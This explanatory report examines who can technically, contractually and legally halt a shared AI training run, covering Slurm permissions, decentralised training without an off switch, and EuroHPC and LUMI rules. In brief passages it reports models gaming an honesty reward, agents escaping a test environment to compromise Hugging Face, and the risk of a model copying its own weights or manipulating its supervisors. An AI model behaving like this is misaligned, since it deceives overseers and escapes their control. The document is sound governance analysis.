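# Who can halt a training run in a federated research consortium

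## What does it mean to halt a training run that several institutions share?

A federated research consortium is a group of universities, laboratories and computing centres that work on a joint project while each keeps authority over its own machines and staff. Some consortia now build large AI models on publicly funded supercomputers. In a single company, a researcher who wants to stop a training run can usually find the person able to do it in the same building. In a consortium, the computer's owners, the model's designers, the people who signed the grant and the officials with legal power over them may work in different institutions and countries, and one of them may want to halt a run when another has no duty to carry out the request.

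### Runs, weights and checkpoints

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting days to months, that produces a model. Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. For the most advanced commercial models, this occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

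Public research runs are smaller, though still large by the standards of science. Apertus, an open language model that Swiss institutions released in September 2025, has 70 billion weights. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives about 90 days on 4,096 graphics processors (GPUs) as a realistic length for the run, and puts the electricity for the computation at about 5 gigawatt-hours. At two bytes per weight, the trained model is about 140 gigabytes. It fits on a pocket drive, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

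Machines break during a run of that length, so engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which a stopped run can resume. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports that the Apertus team saved one every 250 iterations, an iteration being one adjustment of the weights. The team chose the interval T with the Young–Daly formula, which balances time spent saving against work lost in crashes. In its simplest form, the formula is T = √(2CM), where C is the time it takes to write a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. At the batch size and speed the paper reports for 4,096 GPUs (16.8 million tokens, or word fragments, per iteration, and 723 tokens per second on each GPU), 250 iterations take about 24 minutes, so cutting the power at the worst moment would destroy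 less than half an hour of a three-month run. The Apertus jobs also stopped on purpose whenever their allotted time on the machine ran out. Each wrote a last checkpoint, and the next job resumed from it with no loss of progress.

A halt is any stop to a training run, whether a pause or a termination. The computer does the same thing in either case. The stop becomes final when people later decide to delete the checkpoints or reassign the machine time.

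A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor its use, cut off abusers, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the developer releases the weights, it loses these controls over every downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, as a release that OpenAI could not reverse. A consortium that has shared weights only with its own members is somewhat better placed because a contract can require them to delete their copies, but no member can prove that it kept none. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running a large model at scale, even one released publicly, still takes specialised computers, most of them in big data centres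 where an authority can intervene.

Every checkpoint contains the model's current weights, so anyone who can read the checkpoint folder halfway through a run has a working, if unfinished, model. Control over the weights therefore matters from the first days of training.

A run may need stopping early because a model can pick up bad habits or dangerous abilities long before it is finished. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed odd behaviour in a model undergoing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was collecting a reward meant for honesty by piling on caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed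 the training tasks and resumed. (OpenAI paused some of its own training for two weeks that summer, as it explained in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).)

### Halting, withholding, restricting

"Shutting down" a shared training run can mean halting the run, withholding the weights, or restricting someone's access to machines, data or weights. A consortium has reason to distinguish these actions, because different bodies may decide on each and because mistakes in each have different consequences.

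Any power to stop can fail by going unused when it is needed or by being used without reason. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of interruption from railways to AI, illustrates both failures with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed the marked button; he died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason can also injure people, because the steps stop immediately under everyone standing on them.

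The main loss from needlessly halting a training run is machine time, about 98,000 GPU-hours per day at the scale of Apertus. If the host (the institution that houses and operates the supercomputer) can lend the idle processors to other projects, science as a whole loses little, but the consortium's allocation of computing time may expire before the model is done.

The harm from a late halt is harder to state. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that a sufficiently powerful model could do serious harm before training ends, by copying its own weights to outside computers or by manipulating the people who supervise it. That was largely conjecture when the paper appeared. It has been harder to dismiss since July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform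 for sharing models, though this happened during an evaluation, not a training run. Even without such a disaster, a delay gives the model more time to learn whatever is wrong with it, and engineers must discard more work to remove the fault.

The imbalance is much greater with weights. A consortium that withholds a harmless model deprives people of real benefits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists several, including private use on local machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research and independent audit. For a publicly funded project, these benefits may be its whole purpose, and a member that gave months of computer time and received no copy could fairly complain. But the consortium can still release the model next month, whereas deciding to withhold a dangerous model a day after posting it achieves almost nothing.

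Restricting access falls somewhere in between. A host can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but the researcher loses days or weeks of work. A restriction does more damage when it is broader than the concern behind it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so, as Perez recounts, it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to the public model returned only on 1 July. A consortium with members from several countries could face the same difficulty with its own staff. If a restriction comes late, the person may already have copied a checkpoint, and closing the account then protects only later work.

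### Federated, distributed and decentralised

In AI, "federated" can also refer to federated learning, a technique for training on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current weights to each site, each site trains on its own data and returns the altered weights, and the server combines the results and sends them out again. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson et al., 2026) describes deployments in US national laboratories. In one, four supercomputers at three laboratories adapted a model of 7 billion weights to chemistry, each working on a different group of tasks. Over eight rounds, the joint model's error measure on test data fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the model consistently did better than any trained by a single site alone.

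Federated learning concerns where the data sits, while a federated consortium concerns who has authority over whom. Either can exist without the other. One company can use federated learning across its own offices, and seven universities can pool all their data on one machine. When a consortium does use federated learning, the data stays at each site, but the weights travel to every site in every round. This protects the members' data but creates more copies of the model that they would have to track if they ever decided to withhold it.

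Kryś and colleagues draw a further distinction, which they say policy debates often blur. Distributed training takes place on several physically distant pools of computers with a central entity coordinating the work. Decentralised training uses computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinating entity. They set out the possibilities by the number of parties that contribute computers and the number of places where the computers stand:

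| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One contributing party** | Centralised training (Grok 3) | Distributed training (GPT-4.5) |
| **Many contributing parties** | Hypothetical; no example given | Decentralised training (INTELLECT-1) |

In both kinds of long-distance training, each site holds a full copy of the model, trains it on a share of the data and periodically synchronises with the others. This used to be impractical over an ordinary internet connection. In an illustration by Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes 4 seconds to process and a synchronisation takes 60, so a machine that synchronises after every batch spends 6.25 per cent of its time on training. Newer algorithms can synchronise once every 500 batches, which raises the figure to about 97 per cent. Each site works alone between synchronisations, and a stop at one site need not stop the rest.

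Full decentralisation is a serious obstacle to control because the machines coordinate directly with one another, and if some drop out, the network reorganises itself and continues training. No training system had fully adopted this design by mid-2025, though some developers were aiming for it.

A research consortium does not fit neatly into the grid. Its number of contributors and locations would place it in the same corner as INTELLECT-1, but under the written definition, which depends on whether a central entity coordinates the work, it is doing distributed training. The definition is the better guide here because a consortium has a coordinator and a short list of hosts, all of which can be identified and contacted. But the coordinator is in a weaker position than OpenAI was with GPT-4.5, since it manages a joint project on machines that other institutions control.

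### Four kinds of authority

Perez divides any arrangement for stopping a machine into four parts: what the technology allows, who has authority to stop what, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. In a consortium, authority can be further divided into four things that different bodies may hold.

One form of the power to halt a run is the technical ability to stop the computation, with or without permission. During the Apertus run, both the scientific teams and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had this ability. The teams wrote the scripts that launched the jobs and saved the checkpoints, and the centre ran the machine and assigned its processors.

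The operator can stop a job because the host is entitled to decide what runs on its own equipment. The host has to consider all its users, so it may have reasons to stop a job that are unrelated to how dangerous a model is. During the Apertus project, someone launched large-scale web crawling from inside the Swiss centre, and outside internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. Coles and colleagues note that if the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, other scientific work hosted there would have suffered.

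The consortium's right to decide comes from the agreement among its members. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) identifies this kind of body by a principle from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, that most of those affected by the rules can take part in changing them. In a firm, by contrast, the owners set the rules, and under a regulator, statute sets them. The principle leaves open whether a vote of the members binds a host that disagrees.

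The last power is the legal power to compel, which belongs to courts, regulators and ministries. The American order of June 2026 was one use of it. Its coverage is patchy. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez examined, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

One institution can hold several of these powers at once. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the same institution may be collaborator, infrastructure operator, model user and auditor. When it stops a job, its partners may reasonably want to know which role it acted in, because the agreement may allow the stop in one role and forbid it in another.

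Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use them. With robots and vehicles, the means themselves were mostly lacking. The incidents come from systems in use, so they bear on training runs only by analogy, but a job on a supercomputer looks more like the fraud, deepfake and scoring cases, since its operators can end it. Even for a single government-run project, which needs fewer permissions than a run shared by seven institutions, Hastings-Woodhouse judges that pausing a run is technically simple and that the delay would come from getting permission.

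### Day 20

Suppose that seven institutions agree to train a model for 60 days. One of them, the coordinator, represents the group to its funders and manages the joint work. Three of the seven each host a supercomputer that trains a full copy of the model and synchronises with the other two. On day 20, a team of consortium researchers evaluates the latest checkpoint and finds that the model can break into the control systems of a water utility without human help. The team is fairly sure of the result but has run the test only once, and would like two weeks to repeat it. The consortium has 40 days of machine time left and may not be able to extend it.

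The evaluators know the most about the danger but may not have an operator's account on any of the machines. Each host can end the job on its own machines, but its terms of use may cover only faults and misuse, and a model with dangerous capabilities is arguably neither. If one host acts alone, the other two may continue the run. The coordinator can call a meeting, where a member that has committed its budget to the model can argue, perhaps correctly, that a single test proves nothing. A ministry could perhaps order the host in its own country to stop, but it would have no power over the machines abroad. Even if the run were halted, three institutions would each still have a copy of the day-20 checkpoint on disk. Who can stop the run in this situation, and whose refusal would be enough to keep it going?

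## Who is technically able to stop the computation?

On day 20 of the example, the quickest way to stop the run is to type a command on each of the three supercomputers. Each machine's job scheduler, the program that divides its processors among users, carries out the command only if the person who typed it has the required level of permission. The manuals for Slurm, a widely used scheduler, define these levels exactly. Slurm is a good guide to the usual levels, but hosts can change some of its rules or use other software, so a consortium would have to check each machine.

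### From the job's owner to the power supply

The researcher who submitted a job owns it and can cancel it at any time. SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, documents the cancel command in the manual page *scancel*. The page gives the right to cancel a job to its owner and to root, the account with unlimited rights over the machine. If an ordinary colleague on the same project tries to cancel the job, they get an error message and the job keeps running, even if they helped write the training code. The evaluators in the example can't cancel the job either, unless one of them submitted it.

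The coordinator of the project's Slurm account ranks above the job's owner. Slurm charges jobs to accounts, and a host can appoint a coordinator to manage everything in one of them. This role is unrelated to the institution that coordinates a consortium. SchedMD's *User Permissions* says that a coordinator is usually an account manager and can cancel or requeue any job in the account. Feinstein (2023), in *How to elevate a user for restricted semi-admin permissions*, asked SchedMD how to let one user cancel colleagues' jobs without giving that user power over the rest of the machine. Ben Roberts, replying on the company's support site, recommended the coordinator role because it carries no special privileges outside the account.

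The evaluators would need that role on each of the three machines, and only the hosts can grant it. Dartmouth Research Computing's *Slurm Coordinator Role* tells researchers to email the computing staff, who make the appointment themselves. A consortium that wants its evaluators able to stop a job on a Sunday night therefore has to arrange this before the run begins. The role also lets its holder add users and change their limits, and a host may hesitate to give those powers to an evaluator from another institution.

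The host's own staff hold the highest ranks. Operators can cancel or suspend any job on the machine, and administrators can also reconfigure the scheduler and control the hardware. Together with the rules on cancelling, SchedMD's *scontrol*, the manual page for the command that manages jobs and machines, gives the following rights:

| | Cancel the job | Suspend and resume it | Lift a hold placed by the host's staff | Power down the machines |
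|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Job owner** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Account manager** | Yes, any job in the account | Yes, any job in the account | No | No |
| **Operator** | Yes, any job | Yes, any job | Yes | No |
| **Administrator** | Yes, any job | Yes, any job | Yes | Yes |

An owner can end a job permanently but cannot suspend it, probably because suspension releases the job's processors to other users, who may still be using them when the job resumes. Suspension is also a poor way to get the two weeks that the evaluators want, because a suspended job stays in the machine's memory, as SchedMD's *Gang Scheduling* notes, and some systems do not support suspension.

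It is simpler to cancel the job and later start a new one from a checkpoint. When someone cancels a job, Slurm signals its processes to terminate, waits for a period the host has set, and then kills any that are still running. If that period is long enough, the training script can use it to save a last checkpoint. Otherwise the run loses everything since its last regular save, which for Apertus would have been less than half an hour of work.

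Keeping a run stopped is harder than stopping it, because a long run usually consists of many consecutive jobs, and the team can submit another after one is cancelled. The host's staff can stop a run more durably by placing a hold, which prevents a waiting job from starting. If they let the current job reach its time limit and save its checkpoint before holding the next one, no work is lost. A job's owner can also place a hold and later lift it. Only staff can lift a hold that staff placed or extend a job beyond its planned end, so the research team can stop a run on its own but needs the host's cooperation to continue it.

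Administrators can also shut down the machines through Slurm. A slow shutdown lets running jobs finish first, while a forced one immediately cancels every job on the chosen machines, including other people's jobs if they share those machines with the training job.

The people who run the building can cut the electricity, which is cruder still. Data centres meter their power use, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the readings alone do not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. They could still help check that a host has done what it promised. The Apertus run used about 55,000 kilowatt-hours a day on average, and a drop of that size would show on a meter unless another job took over the processors.

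Some researchers have proposed chips that would count their own operations and halt automatically at a set limit. Ansari says these still need research and development. He cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so a consortium planning a run now cannot rely on them.

Control of the network matters much more when training runs across several sites than when it runs on a single machine, because the sites have to exchange results. A single-machine job with its data on local disks can often continue without an outside connection.

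### One copy per site, or one model split between them

Each host in the example trains a full copy of the model and synchronises with the others at intervals. The startup Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion weights, on GPUs on different continents. Kryś and colleagues report that its copies synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that pace, a 60-day run would include about 2,300 synchronisations, and if a host left between two of them, the run would lose at most 38 minutes of that host's work.

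If one of three equal sites leaves with 30 days of work remaining, the other two continue at two thirds of the original speed and need 45 days to finish. In general, if m of n equal sites leave with R days remaining, the run will take R × n/(n − m) more days, ignoring synchronisation time and any adjustment to the training method.

If a host leaves on day 20, the remaining 40 days of work will take the other two hosts 60 days. They may not have that long, because their allocations were for 40. If they carry on until the planned end, they will complete two thirds of the remaining work, and the model will get about 78 per cent of its intended training. A host that withdrew because of the water-utility test would slow the run without stopping it, and its partners would probably end up with a more capable model than the one that alarmed the evaluators.

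This assumes that the software tolerates a departure. Standard training libraries fix the list of participants at the start. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that if one participant disappears during an exchange, the rest wait until a time limit expires and then the whole job aborts. The two remaining hosts would have to restart from a checkpoint with a new list, so somebody has to decide to go on without the third host, and the consortium could at least briefly discuss it. With fault-tolerant software, the run continues by default, and the objectors have to persuade the others to stop it.

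Meta's training of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty GPUs or memory. Holding a meeting after each failure would be impractical, so large runs detect failures and restart automatically. Unless someone builds in an exception, the same system will treat a host's withdrawal over safety as a hardware failure and restart the run.

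The consortium could instead split the model so that each site holds only some of its layers and passes its results to the next site. No site could then train without the others, so any one host could halt the run by refusing to take part. Each host would also have only part of the weights, which would affect what it could do with them afterwards.

The drawback of a split run is that an accidental outage at any host stops it, just as a deliberate objection would. If each of three hosts is offline 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a split run is idle for nearly 6 per cent of the time. A fault-tolerant run with a copy at each site loses only about 2 per cent of its total speed. A consortium that wants every host to have a veto might accept the extra lost time, but hosts that differ in reliability could come to resent one another.

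The two designs can also be combined. Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, splits a model into stages but gives each stage to several machines. Avraham and colleagues used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion weights in seven stages, over 40 days. The public contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, over ordinary internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout. Departures would halt such a run only if all the machines holding any one stage were gone at once. A consortium with six hosts could do the same by splitting a model into three parts and giving each part to two hosts. The run would slow if one host left and halt if both hosts holding the same part left.

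Machines that leave a training run completely may do less damage than machines that stay but don't participate fully. In smaller tests on models of about a billion weights, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines took part in averaging the weights. Training recovered fully once the system removed the failing machines from the list.

In some designs, a withdrawal can stop part of the model from training while the rest continues. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a system that divides a model into blocks that train separately. If no update for a block arrives before the deadline, the system keeps the old version of that block and moves on.

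Toth and Oprisa simulated missing updates on a single GPU. The model's prediction error was 1.91 when every update arrived, 2.16 when 61 per cent did and 2.45 when 50 per cent did. They conclude that quality falls sharply below roughly 60 per cent participation. That threshold looks imprecise, since another of their settings had an error of only 2.29 with 22 per cent participation. But the simulation suggests that a host leaving such a run could damage the model without stopping the computation.

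### Stopping rights in the training software

Slurm controls what happens on each machine. A run across several machines also uses a second layer of software to connect them, which has its own points of control.

In ordinary federated learning, whoever operates the central server can end the joint run by not starting another round, though each site keeps the weights from the previous round. A site can only withhold its own contribution. In a research consortium, the server would probably belong to the coordinator, which could then stop the joint run even if it owned none of the supercomputers. The hosts could continue training on their own machines, but they would be training separate models.

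The startup Nous Research has tried to replace the operator with a program. Its Psyche network trains models on computers in many places. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the network's central component, a "coordinator" that keeps the list of participants and determines when the run moves from one phase to the next. Psyche's coordinator is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly).

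Psyche divides training into epochs of, for example, 500 steps. At the start of an epoch, the program waits until a minimum number of computers have connected and loaded the model. It then uses a random number to assign training data to each computer. The computers share their results, and some of them act as witnesses, confirming that the others did their work. If the number of computers drops below the minimum, or too few witnesses report, the program ends the epoch early. Some of the computers save a checkpoint, and the program waits again for enough computers to be ready.

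Participants can trigger this automatic pause by leaving. If n computers take part and the minimum is m, the run stops after n − m + 1 departures. If three hosts each counted as one participant, a minimum of three would let any host halt training by disconnecting. With a minimum of two, two hosts would have to disconnect, and the objector in the example could again only slow the run. An engineer might choose the minimum only to avoid wasting computing time, without realising that it also determines which hosts have a veto.

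The same rule governs restarting. A run that has fallen below the minimum stays in the waiting phase until it has enough participants again, then resumes whether or not anyone has dealt with the reason for the departures. If hosts left because of a dangerous test result, a newcomer who didn't know about the test could restart the run by joining. A consortium that used this rule would probably want a separate condition for resuming after a safety stop.

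Psyche also removes individual computers. When one fails to deliver its results, the others report this to the coordinator program, which drops it after enough reports and has others redo its share of the data. All of these measures respond to poor connections or missing work, not to what the model has learned. Nous Research does not specify in its description whether whoever set up a run can also pause it by hand.

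### The "no off-switch" problem

Some developers want to go further and remove every central point of control. Kryś and colleagues identify two functions that tend to create one: combining the updates, and assigning and monitoring the work. In a true peer-to-peer network, the participating computers would do both among themselves. They would check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and a new computer would get its instructions and a copy of the weights from its peers.

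Nobody could then stop the whole run, since the network would continue without anyone who left. Kryś and colleagues credit Alexander Long with recognising this "no off-switch" problem in 2024, and a year later they found no clear solution. Long works at Pluralis Research and is one of the developers of Agora.

Some of these developers see the lack of an off switch as an advantage. Nous Research calls its network "censorship-resistant" and objects to closed companies deciding what values a model should have. An organisation that can halt a dangerous run can also halt one that threatens its profits or offends its government. Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralisation is good overall, but they suggest that intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay well behind the best ones and defences against misuse keep up. This argument is little help to a consortium that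 has just found a dangerous ability in its own model.

The networks that existed in 2026 were less leaderless than they aimed to be. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes runs that smart contracts coordinate "with no human intermediary", but it also sets out which models the network will train next, including a new version of the company's own Hermes model. Choosing future runs gives the company considerable power over the network, although it does not mean the company can stop a run in progress. Gensyn, another startup in the field, keeps an archive of "paused testnet products" in its developer documentation. A testnet is a trial version of a network, and the label suggests that somebody was able to pause these products, but it does not identify who.

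Bittensor is a network that spreads control by paying participants in its own cryptocurrency for AI work. In March 2026 it had 128 active subnets, each devoted to a particular task. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), a subnet has up to 256 participants. Miners do the work and validators score it. Each group receives 41 per cent of the subnet's newly issued coins, and the subnet's owner receives the other 18 per cent.

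The owner's share provides income but does not in itself include a right to stop anything. The validators' scores may matter more, because they determine what miners earn. If the validators scored a training project at zero, its miners could keep their machines on but would earn nothing. A vote backed by enough coins might have the same effect. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) proposes measuring how concentrated this power is by finding the smallest group of wallets that could together gain majority control of a subnet. The smaller the group, the more the network resembles an ordinary organisation with a few large shareholders.

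*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how volunteers trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, using a validator that has more direct control over the model. In each round, participants submit proposed changes to the weights. The validator tests a sample of these by measuring whether they reduce the model's errors on small batches of data. It also compares the improvement on the data it assigned to a participant with the improvement on other data, which helps expose anyone who trained on something else. It then selects which contributions go into the shared model.

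A validator selects whose work enters the shared model, to keep out careless or malicious contributions. If it selected nobody, the model would stay unchanged from one round to the next, however many computers were still running. Participants would find this hard to distinguish from a halt. How much protection this power offers depends on who runs the validator and whether the other participants could replace it.

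Agora centralizes control over who joins a run. Newcomers must go through one program, the Authorizer, which verifies their software, assigns them to a stage and limits how fast they join. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, also hosts the services that save checkpoints and monitor the run. Its software does not combine the weights in one place, and no participant has the whole model.

If the company stopped admitting new machines, those already in the run could keep training for a while. The public run had about fifteen departures a day, and without replacements it would have shrunk until one of its seven stages had no machines left. That would probably have taken days or weeks, depending on how soon the volunteers withdrew their computers.

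## Who may stop a run on Europe's shared supercomputers?

A consortium of European universities would probably train its model on public machines, where law and contract determine who may order a job stopped. Many of the largest belong wholly or partly to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers together with national governments. The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members sit on its Governing Board, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*. National computing centres usually host the machines. For example, CSC in Finland runs LUMI, and CINECA in Italy runs Leonardo.

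### Owners, hosts and shares of time

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) sets the basic rules. EuroHPC is the sole owner of its high-end supercomputers, which can perform at least a billion billion operations a second. It and national authorities jointly own the mid-range machines, which may be up to ten times slower. In both cases, EuroHPC must entrust the machine's operation to a host, so EuroHPC's own staff do not run it.

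The EU pays up to 50 per cent of the cost of buying and running a high-end machine, and up to 35 per cent for a mid-range one. It receives computing time in proportion to what it paid, and the rest goes to the host's country or to the group of countries that financed the machine. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* gives the same range for the supercomputers the JU bought under earlier rules, from 35 per cent of the older, smaller ones to 50 per cent of those in LUMI's class.

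EuroHPC decides only who uses the EU's share of a supercomputer, while each country allocates its own share. A consortium might hold hours from both on the same machine. If EuroHPC withdrew the hours it had granted, a national research council could let the run continue unchanged on the country's share.

### The slow route through the Governing Board

EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the conditions for using the EU's share, an administrative task under Article 7(3) of the statutes that the Council attached to the 2021 regulation. The EU holds 50 per cent of the votes and must cast them as a block. For Article 7(3) tasks, the participating states divide the other 50 per cent equally. A decision needs the EU's vote plus at least half of all the states' votes, and absent members still count towards the total.

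Each of the 37 states has about 1.35 per cent of the votes, and a decision needs the support of the Commission and at least 19 states. The Commission can block a proposal alone, and any 19 states can block it together by voting against it or not attending. A run that already has its computing hours needs no further vote, so blocking a proposal to stop it lets it continue.

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended the regulation in January 2026 without changing this rule. It added separate rules for "AI gigafactories", very large computing facilities that private consortia will run. Three decisions that affect control of the machines now need different majorities:

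| Decision | Support needed in addition to the EU's vote |
|---|---|
| Conditions for using the EU's time on a supercomputer | Half of all participating states (19 of 37) |
| Conditions for using the EU's time at a gigafactory | 55 per cent of EU member states (15 of 27), with 65 per cent of the population |
| Sale or decommissioning of a supercomputer | States with half of the national votes, weighted by what each contributed to the machine |

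The Board has to hold only two ordinary meetings a year, although the Commission, the chair or a majority of the states can call an extra one. Between meetings, an Executive Director manages EuroHPC and monitors whether hosts and users follow the access rules. The statutes' long list of the Director's tasks does not include ending a user's job. The Board could probably assign that task in advance, because it may assign any task that the statutes don't give to anyone in particular.

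After a vote, EuroHPC would still have to give the hosts notice. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2023), a template for mid-range machines, requires it to tell a host about changed access rights at least 15 working days "before the start of the use period". Fifteen working days is three weeks, so if the Board in the example met and voted two weeks after the day-20 test, the change would take effect on day 55 at the earliest, with five days of training left. The change might not affect the run at all, because the template does not define "use period" and a run in progress is arguably already inside one. In that case, the new conditions would apply only to later use periods.

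The notice period mainly gives the host time to prepare, so a host that agreed with the Board could presumably act the same day. Machines built for AI may have different terms, since EuroHPC JU later approved another model agreement for them.

The Board may not know there is anything to vote on. EuroHPC's users generally commit to acknowledge the machine in their publications, contribute to events and report when they have finished. EuroHPC JU (2024) set the deadline for that report at three months after the allocation ends. If the example's allocation ended with its run on day 60, a consortium that did only what these terms require could wait until about day 150 to mention what its evaluators found on day 20.

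### The quick route through the host

A host can act within minutes. LUMI's *General Terms of Use* (2026) allows the host to suspend or terminate a user's account without notice if it has "a justified reason to suspect" a breach. The host does not have to prove the breach or consult EuroHPC first.

This power applies to accounts, while a training run belongs to a project with many users. To keep the run stopped, the host would have to suspend everyone on the project who can submit jobs, or place a hold on the waiting ones. (Suspending a user on many sites at once requires separate arrangements, which research computing grids have developed.)

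The project's principal investigator, the researcher responsible to the host for the project, can also restrict access. At LUMI, principal investigators can have users added to or removed from their projects. CINECA (2024) gives principal investigators much the same right over their collaborators. They can use it to remove a team member who is careless with credentials, but a principal investigator who disliked the water-utility result could also remove the evaluator who produced it.

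LUMI's host risks little by stopping a job on weak grounds. Users accept that they work at their own risk, and the host does not promise uninterrupted service or compensation for lost results. A project could sue in the District Court of Helsinki, but the 60 days would almost certainly be over before the court ruled.

A host's obligations to EuroHPC are a stronger restraint. The 2023 template hosting agreement requires hosts to keep the machine accessible to users and to give all users the same quality of service. A host that shut out one project merely because the host's director was uneasy might breach that agreement. The Court of Justice of the European Union hears disputes over hosting agreements.

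Under the same template, a host is not liable for incidents that result from EuroHPC's own instructions. A host worried about liability therefore has a reason to ask the Executive Director for a written instruction before it acts. It is unclear whether the Director could give one without the Board, but even an informal letter might reassure a host that already wanted to stop the job.

### Does a dangerous ability count as misuse?

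LUMI's terms forbid users to share passwords, interfere with other people's work, distribute malicious content, try to bypass security controls or do anything illegal. None of these rules concerns what a trained model could do. In the example, the researchers have behaved properly, but their model has become dangerous.

The host could try to stop the run on one of the existing grounds, but none clearly covers a worrying test result. Users may use LUMI only for the purpose it approved, and both LUMI and CINECA end the right of use when the original purpose is no longer valid. But a project approved to train a general language model is still serving that purpose if the model turns out to be good at breaking into water systems. The ban on illegal activity would cover a breach of the EU's AI Act, but a worrying test result is not in itself a breach. The ban on malicious content might apply if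 someone distributed the model, but by then stopping the run would matter much less.

The model's actions could give the host better grounds to intervene than its abilities do. If the model attacked LUMI's network during a test, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, someone would clearly have breached the security rules, and the host could suspend the accounts involved at once. The evaluators in the example presumably ran their test in an isolated simulation to prevent such an attack, which leaves the host with less reason to intervene.

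LUMI also reserves the right to "modify and terminate any Service at any time". This is the broadest wording in its terms, and a host determined to stop a run might rely on it. But the clause seems intended for withdrawing a service from all users. Using it against one project would be hard to reconcile with the 2021 regulation, which requires the same security and quality of service for all users in the same category.

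Some centres prohibit research on certain subjects. Leibniz-Rechenzentrum's *Principal Investigator's Agreement for Access to HPC resources* (2022), which covers a German national supercomputer outside EuroHPC, requires the project's leader to promise not to use the machine for research on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, missiles or certain surveillance equipment. Training a model to design nerve agents would break that promise. Whether training a general model that picked up the same knowledge from chemistry papers would also break it is much less clear, because the promise concerns what the researchers are working on.

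EuroHPC has slightly loosened its limits on what its machines may be used for. The 2021 regulation stated that their use should focus on civilian applications, and the 2026 amendment removed those words. The change makes little difference to the example, since the preamble to the 2021 regulation already listed cybersecurity work with possible military uses among the intended applications. But a host can no longer cite the civilian focus to question a project with obvious military potential.

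LUMI could add a clear ground for suspension to its terms by giving users two weeks' notice, and anyone who continues to use the machine after that accepts the change. A host that announced a rule on dangerous capabilities on day 20 could apply it on day 34, three weeks earlier than the Board could act even on the hopeful timetable. On mid-range machines under the 2023 template, the host and EuroHPC draft the user terms together, so the host would need EuroHPC to agree. It would be better to add the rule before any run begins, because a rule written in two weeks to stop one project would look unfair to that project, and perhaps to a court.

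### The weights after a suspension

After LUMI terminates an account, the former user has 90 days to request a copy of data that belongs to them, and the host promises a reasonable effort to supply it. Checkpoints are such data, so the former user can still request the model's weights. The terms make no exception when the data is the reason for the termination. If the consortium were shut out on day 20, it could still request the model as it stood that day.

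Arrangements at other hosts have a similar effect. Under IZUM's *EuroHPC Access*, users of the Slovenian supercomputer Vega have up to a month after a project ends to transfer their data, but cannot submit jobs during that time. This is sensible for an ordinary climate model, but in the example it would halt training while giving each member up to a month to download the weights.

LUMI has the right to access, copy and move users' files to protect the security and quality of its service. It could use this right to isolate a checkpoint that seemed to threaten its own systems. The right applies less clearly to a threat outside LUMI, such as one to a water utility, and only a broad reading would let LUMI run its own tests on the model.

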